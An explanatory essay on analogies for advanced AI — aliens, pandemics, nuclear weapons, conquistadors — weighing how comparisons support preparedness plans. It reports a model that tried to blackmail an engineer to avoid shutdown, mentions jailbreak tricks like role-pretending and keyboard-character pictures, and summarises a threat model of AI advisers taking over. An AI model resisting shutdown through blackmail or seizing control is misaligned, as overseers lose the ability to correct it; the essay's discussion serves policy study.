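# Analogies for preparing for advanced AI: first contact, pandemics and nuclear weapons

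## What is an analogy for advanced AI, and when does it support a plan?

An analogy for advanced AI compares AI systems to a better-known thing or event, either to explain what AI is or to argue for a way of dealing with it. Advanced AI means AI systems, present or expected, that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Researchers also use two related terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, though researchers dispute the definition. Transformative AI is AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

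Three comparisons recur among writers who want institutions to prepare for advanced AI. The first is to an alien civilisation that has announced its arrival, leaving humanity some time to decide how to respond. The second is to a coming pandemic, for which governments need surveillance, stockpiles and emergency powers before the first cases appear. The third is to the years just before the atomic bomb, when a few people knew what physicists were about to build and had a chance to plan for its control.

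An argument by analogy starts from a familiar thing, called the source case, and draws a conclusion about an unfamiliar one, called the target case, which here is advanced AI. A disanalogy is a difference between the two cases that weakens the conclusion. Many differences don't weaken it. For example, aliens would come from another star and AI comes from data centres, but whether that matters depends on what the speaker wants to conclude.

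The same comparison can also serve different purposes. A speaker who uses nuclear weapons as an alarm claims only that AI is urgent. One who uses them as a forecast expects AI to unfold as the bomb did, with rival states racing to build it. One who uses them as a template borrows the design of an institution, for example by proposing an AI inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Speakers shift between these uses without saying so, and an audience that has accepted the alarm may agree to the inspectorate without realizing it.

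People who use an analogy as a template usually want preparedness, meaning the plans, people, powers and exercises that an institution puts in place before an event so that it can respond faster or better. One form is the expert team, a standing group of specialists in a government, company or international body that assesses or responds to advanced AI.

How to prepare for advanced AI is a practical question in 2026, and people argue about it using metaphors. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent studies on the website Making Science Public, quotes a headline in which the head of the AI developer Anthropic warns that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. It also quotes a reply from Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, who asked whether guardrails would help on such a path or whether it would be wiser to take another. *Applied History*, from Harvard's Belfer Center,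 lists whether the AI boom risks becoming a bubble among today's pressing policy questions, a comparison that would call for quite different preparations.

### The range of analogies

First contact, pandemics and nuclear weapons are three of many analogies for AI. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), research fellow Matthijs Maas collected 55 from expert, official and public debate. He sorted them into five groups by the aspect of AI each one picks out, and noted what each emphasises to policymakers.

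| Group | What it describes | Some of the analogies | What one of them emphasises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Black box, brain, alien, trick | Alien: inhumanity, incomprehensibility, deception |
| Operation | How AI works | Evolutionary process, agent, pattern-matcher | Pattern-matcher: bias, mimicry, fundamental limits |
| Relation | How people relate to AI as a possible subject | Tool, animal, moral patient, legal entity | Animal: some autonomy, perhaps some protection |
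| Function | How people use AI or could use it | Companion, judge, weapon, critical strategic asset | Critical strategic asset: state races, proliferation |
| Impact | Unintended risks, benefits and side-effects | Pollutant, "algorithmic black swan", revolutionary technology | Black swan: diffuse harms, catastrophic tail risks |

Two of the three comparisons above appear in this atlas. Nuclear weapons are its example of a critical strategic asset. The alien entry describes what AI is like to deal with but includes no arrival date, so planners can take little from it. The atlas has no pandemic entry. The nearest is probably the "algorithmic black swan", which Maas connects with calls for "algorithmic preparedness". He presents the list as non-exhaustive, so the omission may mean very little.

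Maas argues more broadly that metaphors affect policy at five stages, starting well before any law. They first influence innovation. For example, the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers committed to electric vehicles after General Motors cancelled its EV1. They also influence the academic study of a technology's impacts by drawing some disciplines to the subject and not others. Third, they help set the regulatory agenda. Campaigners gained support for bans on blinding lasers and landmines by emphasizing the visceral injuries these weapons cause, but had less success with "killer robots". Once officials are working on an issue, metaphors make some policy tools seem more natural than others. An official who thinks of AI as a product will turn to product-safety law, which may do nothing about risks that arise during development. Finally, metaphors shape how legislatures and courts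 respond. In copyright suits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the models collage tools, while others compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a work.

Policymakers and researchers use existing institutions as templates at the fourth of these stages, the framing of policy. Proposals for an international AI body often borrow from the IAEA, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the World Trade Organization or the physics laboratory CERN. Maas argues that choosing one of these models implicitly compares AI to what that body deals with, and so affects which problems seem to need global governance and whether a new organisation seems feasible. He does not think this influence is absolute, and cites an experiment in which metaphors for crime had a real but limited effect.

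Maas warns against using metaphors without reflection. Presenting one metaphor hides the fact that several are always available, each with its own account of how to regulate the technology. A metaphor can mislead by missing a key trait of the technology or by attributing one it lacks. Metaphors also limit how well people understand a technology on its own terms. As a remedy, Maas proposes asking, among other questions, which features a metaphor emphasizes, which it obscures, and what other metaphor could have been chosen for the same feature.

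He writes that a metaphor "cannot be 'wrong,' only more tenuous" and more or less suitable for some purpose, and The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reads him the same way. That seems right for metaphors as descriptions, but it helps less once a speaker uses one as a premise. "AI is like a pandemic" may be neither true nor false, but "stockpiles helped in past pandemics for a reason that also holds for AI" makes two factual claims, and evidence can refute either.

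### How philosophers and historians judge the argument

In the simplest argument from analogy, two cases are alike in certain known respects, the source case has some further feature, and we conclude that the target case has that feature too, or one like it. The premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and the strength of that support varies widely, as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) show. The support is strong when engineers predict the stresses in an unbuilt structure by measuring water flowing through a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. It is much weaker in Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that it was "not unreasonable" to think the other planets had inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does.

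Reid's modesty points to two meanings of "plausible" that matter for AI. A plausible conclusion may have a certain probability of being true, or it may merely deserve investigation. If an analogy is used as an alarm, its conclusion only has to deserve investigation. A forecast needs some degree of probability, and a template needs grounds for believing that a particular measure will work. A general resemblance, however vivid, can't provide those grounds.

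Counting similarities is not enough to measure an analogy's strength, because some similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, and textbooks still teach that more similarities make an analogy stronger and more differences make it weaker. But the relation "has the same colour as" between swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" between line segments, and the fact that swans of one colour commonly gather in groups is no reason to infer that congruent line segments do.

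In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to separate relevant similarities from irrelevant ones. She set out the two cases in parallel columns. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the columns, and vertical relations connect features within a single column. Her causal condition requires the vertical relations in the source case to be causal, so the features that the two cases share must be causally related to the further feature that the argument infers in the second case. She also required that the known differences include no property or causal relation essential to the source case. By this standard, the old comparison between heat and a flowing fluid became unacceptable when physicists found that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

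Hesse's conditions are probably too strict as a general theory. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour and sulphurous smell, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning as it attracted the fluid. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to pointed metal. Paul Bartha, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, therefore proposed two looser requirements in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009). First, an analogical argument must state a definite connection in the source case between the shared features and the feature being inferred, whether that connection is a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case. This rules out any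 critical disanalogy, meaning a difference that affects a feature on which the connection depends.

The looser standard helps emergency plans less than it might appear to, because saying that a preparation helped is already a causal claim. Franklin also ended his list with a call for the experiment, which he could have carried out. A government that copies a pandemic plan for AI cannot test it on repeated arrivals of advanced AI and keep what works. Easwaran, reviewing *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them when they don't yet understand a subject well enough for anything better. Advanced AI is one of the subjects that people don't yet understand that well.

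Psychologists have studied which analogies people find compelling. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), Dedre Gentner argued that an analogy matches the relations between objects and can ignore the objects themselves. An atom looks nothing like the solar system, but in both, smaller bodies go round a larger one. People prefer analogies that match whole systems of relations, tied together by higher-order relations such as "causes", and they fill gaps in the target case by completing the pattern. These completions are guesses, and Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) lists the tests they must pass: the mapping must be consistent, the inference must not contradict what people already know about the target, and if someone has a goal, the inference should be relevant to it.

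People tend to recall cases that resemble the present one on the surface. Gentner describes an experiment in which participants had to find a persuasive analogy for a new scenario among films they had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario looked like the film, 70 per cent retrieved the film and used it, compared with 30 per cent when the scenario shared the film's structure but not its look. Expertise helps people recognise structure. According to The SAGE Encyclopedia of Lifespan Human Development (2018), novice students asked to sort physics problems put those with blocks on a slope together, while physicists sort by the principle that solves the problem. The comparisons that first occur to people thinking about AI may well be the ones with similar imagery.

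Shared structure doesn't guarantee a strong analogy either. Some scientists have taken the microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes as a reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. The lakes are more like Mars today than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, because Mars today is also cold. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this example against Gentner's principle. Likewise, an extra similarity can weaken the argument for a plan if the shared feature makes the plan less likely to work.

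Historians who advise governments have developed a simpler method. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard wanted to slow what they saw as a rush from a new situation to a decision. According to *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024), their method begins with listing what is known, unclear and presumed about the present case. When someone brings up an analogy, the staff then list its likenesses and differences. In May's version, described in the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, the user writes the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper, draws a line down the middle, labels the columns "similar" and "different", and consults a historian if they cannot put at least three points in each. Neustadt and May also suggested that advisers put odds on the outcomes they expect and ask what new evidence would change a presumption.

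They assumed that officials would use analogies whatever scholars thought of the practice. They also held that considering several analogies usually does more good than fixing on one, a point The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* draws from their work. The two columns seem a sound check on hasty comparison, but they are a weak measure of support because a count ignores how much each entry matters. One of the manifesto's writers compared the United States and China today with the European powers of 1914 and found seven salient similarities and seven instructive differences. He concluded that war was likelier than he had thought but still unlikely. Since the totals were equal, his conclusion must have come from the weight he gave to particular entries.

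Perhaps nobody can reduce such weighing to a rule or template. The philosopher John Norton argues that facts specific to the cases justify each analogical inference, and Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formal schema exists. Henry Kissinger, whom the manifesto quotes, made a similar point about statecraft: "History is not a cookbook offering pretested recipes."

### From a comparison to a plan

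Even without a universal rule, we can write out the argument a template needs. Let P be a preparation, such as a stockpile, an inspectorate or an expert team, and let F be a feature of the source case.

1. In the source case, preparation P helped.
2. P helped because the source case had feature F.
3. Advanced AI has F.
4. So P would help with advanced AI.

Speakers rarely state the second step. They usually say that P worked against pandemics and that AI resembles a pandemic, and leave the audience to assume that P worked because of something pandemics and AI share. When the full argument is written out, readers can check whether P helped, whether F was the reason, and whether AI has F.

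Whether P helped is a question for historians and evaluators. A disaster can end well even if the plan for it had no effect, and some celebrated preparations may turn out never to have been used. Evaluators therefore have to ask what would have happened without the plan. Some historians distrust this kind of "what if" reasoning, but the Belfer Center's manifesto defends it on the ground that every claim about causes relies on it.

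Hesse and Bartha pressed the question of whether F was the reason. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Project* quotes Mark Twain on a cat that sits down on a hot stove-lid. She will never sit on a hot one again, but she will never sit on a cold one either. Her evidence was sound, but she learned to avoid the lid rather than the heat. An institution can make the same mistake when it copies a success. It may copy an admired agency's name, size and place in the government, even though the agency worked because it had a legal right to enter buildings.

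To find out whether AI has F, we have to study AI rather than history. AI may also have F only to some degree, or only for a time. Maas's survey gives an example from computing. In the 1990s, American export controls set thresholds for "high-performance computers" that treated the technology as far more static than it was. A plan that fits AI systems this year could likewise stop fitting them.

An argument that passes all three checks supports P but doesn't prove it, because AI may have some other feature that would stop P from working, as cold does for life on Mars. If the argument fails any check, this comparison is not a reason for P, though there may be other reasons. Failing a check also doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, which needs separate evidence.

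### A flood plan for earthquakes

A hypothetical example without AI shows how the checks work. A river town has a good flood plan. Geologists report a fault under the nearby hills, and the council, short of time and money, proposes to retitle the flood plan and adopt it for earthquakes.

| Part of the flood plan | Why it helped in floods | Do earthquakes share that feature? | Does it carry over? |
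|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation routes | Many people had to leave a dangerous area, and not all of them knew a safe way out | Yes, though people leave after the event and not before it | Yes, once engineers have checked the bridges |
| Command post | Police, fire crews and hospitals had to act on the same information | Yes | Yes |
| River gauges | Water rises upstream hours before it reaches the town | No; an earthquake gives seconds of warning at best | No |
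| Sandbags | Crews had hours in which to build a barrier, and a barrier holds back water | No, on both counts | No |

Floods and earthquakes have a lot in common on the surface. Both are natural hazards that wreck houses and displace families, and the same fire brigade responds to both. Anyone who drew up May's two columns would quickly fill the left one with similarities. Warning time would be a single line among the differences on the right, but half the plan depends on it. The command post does not, because several services must work together whether they have ten hours' warning or none.

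So the council has to ask whether an earthquake is like a flood separately for each part of the plan. The other checks can change those answers. Suppose that in the last flood the river came round the end of the sandbag wall, and that people remember the sandbags fondly because half the town spent the night filling them. Then the sandbags failed even in the flood, so the flood is no reason to include them in an earthquake plan. Or suppose the command post worked because all the services had staff in one room, but the council believes it worked because it stood on the riverbank, in sight of the water. The council would then copy the location and leave out the staffing.

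Striking out the gauges and sandbags is not evidence about how likely an earthquake is, so it should not reassure a councillor. Even a careful reading of the flood plan can also miss important measures. A building code that keeps houses standing probably saves the most lives in an earthquake, but it is not in the plan because the town had no reason to write one for floods.

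## What follows if advanced AI is like an alien arrival?

Unlike pandemics and nuclear weapons, an alien arrival has no historical record to study, because it has never happened. People have to imagine both the event and how institutions would respond before they can ask what it means for AI. Writers keep using the comparison anyway, probably because it quickly makes the point that advance warning of something more capable than us ought to change what we do.

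### From the 2014 message to Hinton's fleet

An early version of this analogy appeared in *Stephen Hawking*, a 2014 article in The Independent by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. Then they imagined a message from a superior alien civilisation: "We'll arrive in a few decades." Humanity probably wouldn't just answer, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", they wrote, but that was more or less what was happening with AI. They saw little serious research on the problem outside non-profit institutes, of which they named four. Three of the writers sat on the advisory board of one of these institutes, the Centre for the Study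 of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014).

Russell reworked the story in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where the aliens send an email, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years," and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. In March 2023 Russell and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. He found the reaction to the letter encouraging and told TIME that "humanity returned to the office".

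Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has used several versions of the alien analogy. When he left Google in 2023, The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* quoted him as saying that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite realised "because they speak very good English". In a later interview with the podcast Keen On America, he argued that people should be as concerned as if a telescope had picked up an invasion fleet, according to the host's summary, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*. The phrase "alien beings" then appeared in the titles of his talks, including a July 2025 session (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025) and a May 2026 lecture (MIT IMES, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2026). In October 2026 he told the Guardian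 that people are creating alien beings and have only "a couple of years to adapt", according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, told ABC News that summoning an alien species is an apt comparison for building superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people. Life.ru's *«Довольно страшно»* reports the interview in Russian.

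The choice of verb matters for planning. In Russell's email, the aliens decide to come, and humanity can only prepare. If people create or summon the aliens, they can also decide to wait or not to do it at all.

### The argument from a dated warning

The 2014 article and Russell's email make roughly the same argument:

1. If a more capable civilisation gave a few decades' notice of its arrival, humanity would start preparing at once, and would be right to.
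2. The prospect of advanced AI amounts to such a notice.
3. Humanity has not seriously started to prepare.
4. So humanity is behaving irrationally.

The first premise combines a prediction about what governments would do with a judgement about what they should do, and the argument depends only on the judgement. Even if governments would ignore the aliens, or take twenty years to agree on who should answer them, that would make ignoring AI consistent but no more sensible.

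I think the second premise is the weakest, partly because of the date.

 

An alien fleet's arrival date would come from the aliens, who control the schedule, whereas dates for AI come from forecasters who often disagree with one another and with their own earlier estimates. Russell himself wasn't firmly committed to the date in his email. In *Russell’s Human Compatible*, a review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson quotes him as calling the arrival of superintelligent AI "inherently unpredictable" and putting his own timeline at about eighty years, longer than the typical AI researcher's. Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he now says he was wrong by about a factor of three. A planner who took the 2019 email literally would have aimed to finish between 2049 and 2069, which is at least twenty years too late on Hinton's figure of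 October 2026.

The story also assumes that the message is genuine, which sceptics about AI dispute. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not grounded on science". Someone who agrees with Huang can rationally ignore the aliens' email as spam. The four scientists of 2014 did give reasons for expecting superhuman machines, but those reasons concern physics and computing, and the comparison with aliens makes them neither stronger nor weaker.

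The third premise was easier to defend in 2014 than it is now. Governments have since set up expert teams, and in October 2026, Constantin reports, Hinton and about 400 other scientists called for a global organisation that would write rules for confining AI models with hacking skills and keep a log of failures. Hinton now complains that preparation is insufficient rather than absent. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that people are not putting "nearly enough effort" into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI. He may be right, but the alien analogy can't support his claim, because nobody knows how much preparation for aliens would be enough.

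### The claim that AI minds are alien

In his remark about good English, Hinton also claims that AI systems think in ways foreign to us and that their fluency hides this. One of his reasons is that digital minds can share what they learn. Developers can run many copies of one neural network, let each learn from different data, and pool the adjustments that training makes to their internal connections, so that every copy has what all of them learned. People can only pass on knowledge by talking, writing and showing.

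The mistakes that AI systems make provide more direct evidence. The first of the three essays in *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (Schneier, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, compares these mistakes with human ones. People tend to go wrong at the edges of their knowledge. Their errors cluster, get worse with fatigue, and usually come with some awareness of ignorance. Someone who is bad at calculus, for example, will often admit it. The errors of large language models in early 2025 were spread more evenly across subjects, so a model might handle a difficult business problem and then make a basic error about what money is. The models also made these errors with full confidence.

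Institutions have spent centuries building safeguards against human error. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospitals count surgical instruments before closing a wound. Some of these safeguards, such as double-checking, carry over to AI, though a model may produce a plausible but false explanation for its mistake. Other useful checks, such as asking the same question many times in slightly different words, would be intolerable for a person.

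Schneier and Sanders also found that models are stranger in some ways than in others. Small changes in wording can produce very different answers from a model, but pollsters see the same thing in people. Some of the tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, would also work on a tired person, while others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of keyboard characters, would fool no human. How "alien" a model is therefore varies by degree, and researchers can measure it one behaviour at a time.

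Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, rejects Hinton's language altogether. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, quotes his reply that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of actual beings. Hinton disagrees, and the abstract of his lecture *Living with Alien Beings* calls it a "crazy idea" that language models are just stochastic parrots, meaning systems that recombine words without understanding them. Hinton's warning seems to hold even if Marcus is right, although Lichtenberg thinks it would lose much of its force. A system could outsmart financial markets and develop weapons people can't understand, the dangers described in the 2014 article, without having any experiences. Marcus's objection bears more on whether AI systems have interests than on whether they are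 dangerous.

Someone who says only that AI is "like aliens" could mean that it will arrive by a particular date or that its mind will be unlike ours. Either claim can be true without the other, and they call for different preparations. If a superhuman system that thinks much as people do were due in five years, institutions would need a programme that works backwards from the deadline, with money, staff and decisions assigned to each year. If AI never surpassed people but kept making bizarre mistakes in hospitals and banks, a deadline would be useless. Institutions would instead need research into how the systems reach their answers, along with safeguards designed for their particular errors.

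### A "SETI for AGI"

In the third of those essays, the AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik call for a "SETI for AGI", a research effort modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. They complain that companies study the safety and social effects of AGI only as far as their leaders see fit, and that universities lack the resources for a large effort. They think even a small chance of AGI justifies more rigorous study.

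SETI grew out of a 1959 paper in which the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested how to search for interstellar messages. The following year the astronomer Frank Drake pointed an 85-foot dish in West Virginia at two Sun-like stars and found no signal (Charbonneau, 2024, *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*). Begoli and Sadovnik use the field's later practice as their model.

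| Step | SETI's practice | Begoli and Sadovnik's proposal for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Look for narrowband radio signals, which researchers think only intelligent life produces | Settle what "general" and "intelligence" mean, and whether AGI must be conscious |
| Detect | Search for a signal that stands out from the cosmic background | Test several dimensions of intelligence, starting with IQ tests and adding tests of creative problem-solving, rapid learning, reasoning and goal-directed behaviour |
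| Verify | Have experts check the type of signal and whether it repeats, with assessments at several facilities | Design new evaluations, because tests for humans may rest on assumptions that fail for machines |
| Agree protocols | Follow post-detection rules on validation, transparency and international cooperation | Write internationally recognised rules on transparency and safety, and begin discussing ethics, including what rights an AGI might have |

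The last row refers to SETI's post-detection protocols, which are agreed but voluntary steps for verifying, announcing and answering a signal. The International Academy of Astronautics adopted the first set in 1989. Under it, discoverers should rule out other explanations, let other observatories check the signal, inform astronomers and the UN Secretary-General, publish openly, and send no reply before international consultations. The academy adopted a shorter version in 2010, and a task group of its SETI committee published a draft revision in 2025. Researchers at the University of St Andrews launched a SETI Post-Detection Hub in 2022 to plan for matters the protocols barely cover, such as how to interpret a message and how societies might react.

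It is harder to define what counts as AGI than what counts as a sign of aliens. SETI researchers could look for signals they don't expect nature to produce. AI systems learn from human writing, so a passage that looks like insight, or like a wish to survive, may echo the training text. Astronomers have a similar problem with radio interference from Earth, but they can point the telescope away from the star and see whether the signal persists. Researchers have no comparable way to separate a language model's intelligence from the human writing it learned from.

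An observatory in another country can verify a detection by looking at the same star, and it needs nobody's permission to do so. But a company's AI model is stored on the company's own servers, and outside scientists can examine it only if the company agrees or the law requires it. A SETI for AGI would therefore need a right of access to companies' models.

The protocols also depend on a moment of discovery. Begoli and Sadovnik expect AGI to emerge slowly, so there may be no single day to inform the Secretary-General. Evaluators could instead set a series of capability thresholds, with different duties at each. Begoli and Sadovnik's essay does not include an equivalent of the rule against replying, which is perhaps the most demanding part of the SETI texts. The closest equivalent for AI would make a company wait for international consultations before it released a system, or even before it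 finished training one.

### How the comparison fares on the three checks

Nobody has ever prepared for an alien fleet, so we can't know whether preparing would help. SETI protocols exist, but astronomers have never confirmed a signal, so the rules on announcing and answering one have never been used for a real one. Only the verification routine is used regularly, on candidate signals that turn out to have ordinary causes.

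People fill the gap in our knowledge of aliens with what they already believe. Hawking warned in 2010 that a more advanced civilisation would probably destroy us. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, points out that he based this on human history. (Historical encounters between unequal societies are a separate analogy, with their own evidence.) Drake instead expected aliens to send "vast libraries of useful information" that would start a new Renaissance. Charbonneau, a historian of science, concludes that we know nothing about alien intelligence and project our anxieties about our own civilisation onto it.

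Some anxieties about alien contact were about AI. The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky warned in 1965 that creating artificial intelligent beings could cause a crisis that destroys a civilisation. When American and Soviet scientists held their first joint SETI conference in 1971, they spent part of an afternoon discussing how AI might revolutionise or destroy the world. Later writers suggested that most intelligence in the universe may be artificial, and Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute expects that any aliens we meet will already have developed AI. This makes the comparison partly circular. If people picture aliens as advanced machines because they already worry about advanced machines, their fear of aliens adds no new evidence about AI.

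The second check is whether we can explain why a preparation works. Independent verification works because a fault in one instrument is unlikely to recur in another at a different site. The same reason applies to AI tests, provided the second group of evaluators doesn't reuse the first group's test and repeat its mistakes. But it comes from ordinary scientific practice, and drug trials would illustrate it as well as SETI does. We have no such explanation for why a general mobilisation against an alien fleet would work. Advance notice helps only if there is something useful to do before the fleet arrives, and nobody knows whether there is.

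On the third check, AI lacks several features of an alien fleet, and each difference changes what a planner should do.

Identifiable companies make AI, and governments can inspect them, fine them and set conditions on what they build. Governments could do none of this to a civilisation light years away. Begoli and Sadovnik acknowledge that AGI would be human-made while alien life is beyond our control. Hinton's preferred remedy also depends on humans building AI. He wants developers to give it something like maternal instincts, arguing that a mother is the only model we have of a more powerful being that cares for a weaker one.

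The alien analogy also leaves out competition among the humans developing AI. The SETI scientist Jill Tarter has described contact as a mirror in which all humans would see themselves as the same when compared with extraterrestrials. So far, AI has done more to divide people than to unite them. Hinton describes a race between companies to build the smartest system, and his interviewer in 2025 raised the rivalry between the United States and China as an obstacle to safety work. Someone who uses the analogy to predict how people will respond to AI may expect a common threat to unite them, and be unprepared for governments and investors who want their own country to develop advanced AI first.

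Begoli and Sadovnik also concede that AI arrives gradually. They expect detection to take years or even decades, whereas alien contact could happen very suddenly. Gradual arrival lets institutions try a safeguard on weaker systems and correct it, which a single landing would not allow. But gradual arrival isn't certain. Russell thought that superintelligent AI could arrive quite suddenly if only one conceptual breakthrough were missing.

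The third difference is that a language model learns from a large part of what people have written, while aliens would share no language or history with us. Learning from human text doesn't make a model safe. Hinton says that one model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being turned off, and that it had picked up the idea from text on the internet. But developers can choose what a model reads, which no one could do with aliens. Hinton makes this point when he asks whether parents would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

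Finally, people can delay AI. In 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared building superhuman AI to encountering an advanced alien civilisation, in an article whose title called for shutting it all down. A shutdown is possible only because AI, unlike an alien fleet, is built by people. A planner who took the analogy literally would work on defences and never consider delay.

How much these differences matter depends on who is planning. A country with no large AI company can't inspect or delay systems that foreign firms are building. For its health ministry, or for a school board anywhere, advanced AI comes from outside on a schedule it doesn't control, much as the aliens would. Hinton makes a similar point about individuals. He thinks AI would have arrived perhaps a week later if he had never worked on it. The comparison fits planners like the ministry and the school board better than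 it fits the governments and companies with the most influence over AI, although even a school board would be dealing with a product that a company makes and supplies under contract.

### The reply that the comparison is only an alarm

Defenders of the analogy can answer that most of these objections miss the point, because nobody who mentions an alien fleet is proposing to copy a plan for one. The 2014 article's one practical conclusion was that people should ask what they can do now to improve their chances. Hinton gave much the same answer to Huang. According to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he told the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that the point of giving numbers is to convey that the risk is serious. He said you wouldn't board a bus if someone told you it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

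This is a good reply, though a limited one. An alarm only has to show that something deserves investigation, and the differences between AI and an alien fleet don't prevent that. Some of them even strengthen the case for investigating. If people would be foolish to ignore aliens they could do little about, they would be more foolish to ignore a technology they can inspect, shape and postpone.

A story about aliens provides no evidence that advanced AI is coming, so the alarm needs other support. Hinton has called his own estimates "gut feelings". The bus analogy also leaves out what people could lose by refusing. A passenger who stays behind can catch the next bus, but the 2014 authors thought AI might help end war, disease and poverty, so postponing it could mean going without great benefits. To weigh that loss against the danger, a government needs evidence about AI systems and the particular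 measure it is considering.

Speakers sometimes add a forecast to the alarm, such as "a couple of years to adapt". A government that believed this would drop any project needing ten years, including some of the slow research that Hinton wants. If he means only that AI is urgent, giving a date is an unnecessary risk. If the two years pass quietly, critics will count the forecast as another failed prediction, and the warning may lose credibility even if the danger hasn't changed.

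## What do historical encounters between unequal societies show?

"First contact" also refers to real first meetings between human societies. People who want to forecast what happens when a more capable party arrives can consult the records of these meetings. Robert Lightfoot of South Georgia State College did this for alien contact in a talk called "Sorry, We Didn't Mean to Break Your Culture", which Centauri Dreams' *Cultural Diffusion and SETI* (2013) describes. Hawking also drew on this history when he warned about aliens, citing Columbus's arrival in the Americas.

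### Three conquests by small forces

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, applied this history to AI. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he argued against what he called a "simplistic model" of military takeover, in which one party needs more power than everyone else combined, and offered three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century.

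Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the Aztec capital, had to fight his way out the next year, and captured the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped its emperor at a meeting he had said would be peaceful, and ruled through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513.

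Kokotajlo credits better technology, but he doubts that it was enough to explain the European conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, he writes, they probably wouldn't have taken Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. His "non-expert guess" is that the Europeans also had more strategic and diplomatic cunning, which came from experience. The Portuguese had spent a century taking ports around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

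He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world even if it starts with few resources, knows little about its target, quarrels internally and has only a moderate edge in technology and skill. An AI system might therefore take over without vastly superior technology. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up as the real rulers. He says the historical cases may be suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

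### Disease, allies and the choice of cases

Readers quickly objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Smallpox and other infections from the Old World killed enormous numbers of people who had no immunity, and Hickman and Boatright (2017), in *Stranger danger*, put the population collapse in the Americas at up to 90 per cent. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fled it, that it killed Cortés's allies as well, and that Cortés still had to fight a huge army to get back in. This is a fair answer for the fall of the city, but it works less well for Peru, where, by Kokotajlo's own account, a plague and a civil war were under way before Pizarro arrived. He allowed that if disease did matter, the lesson would be the narrower one that a moderate advantage can be enough in a time of general chaos.

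His other answer to the objection about disease is Afonso, whose case withstands it best because he had no help from plague or civil war. But Afonso also had more support from home than the others, had better ships, wanted only to hold ports, and conquered the least.

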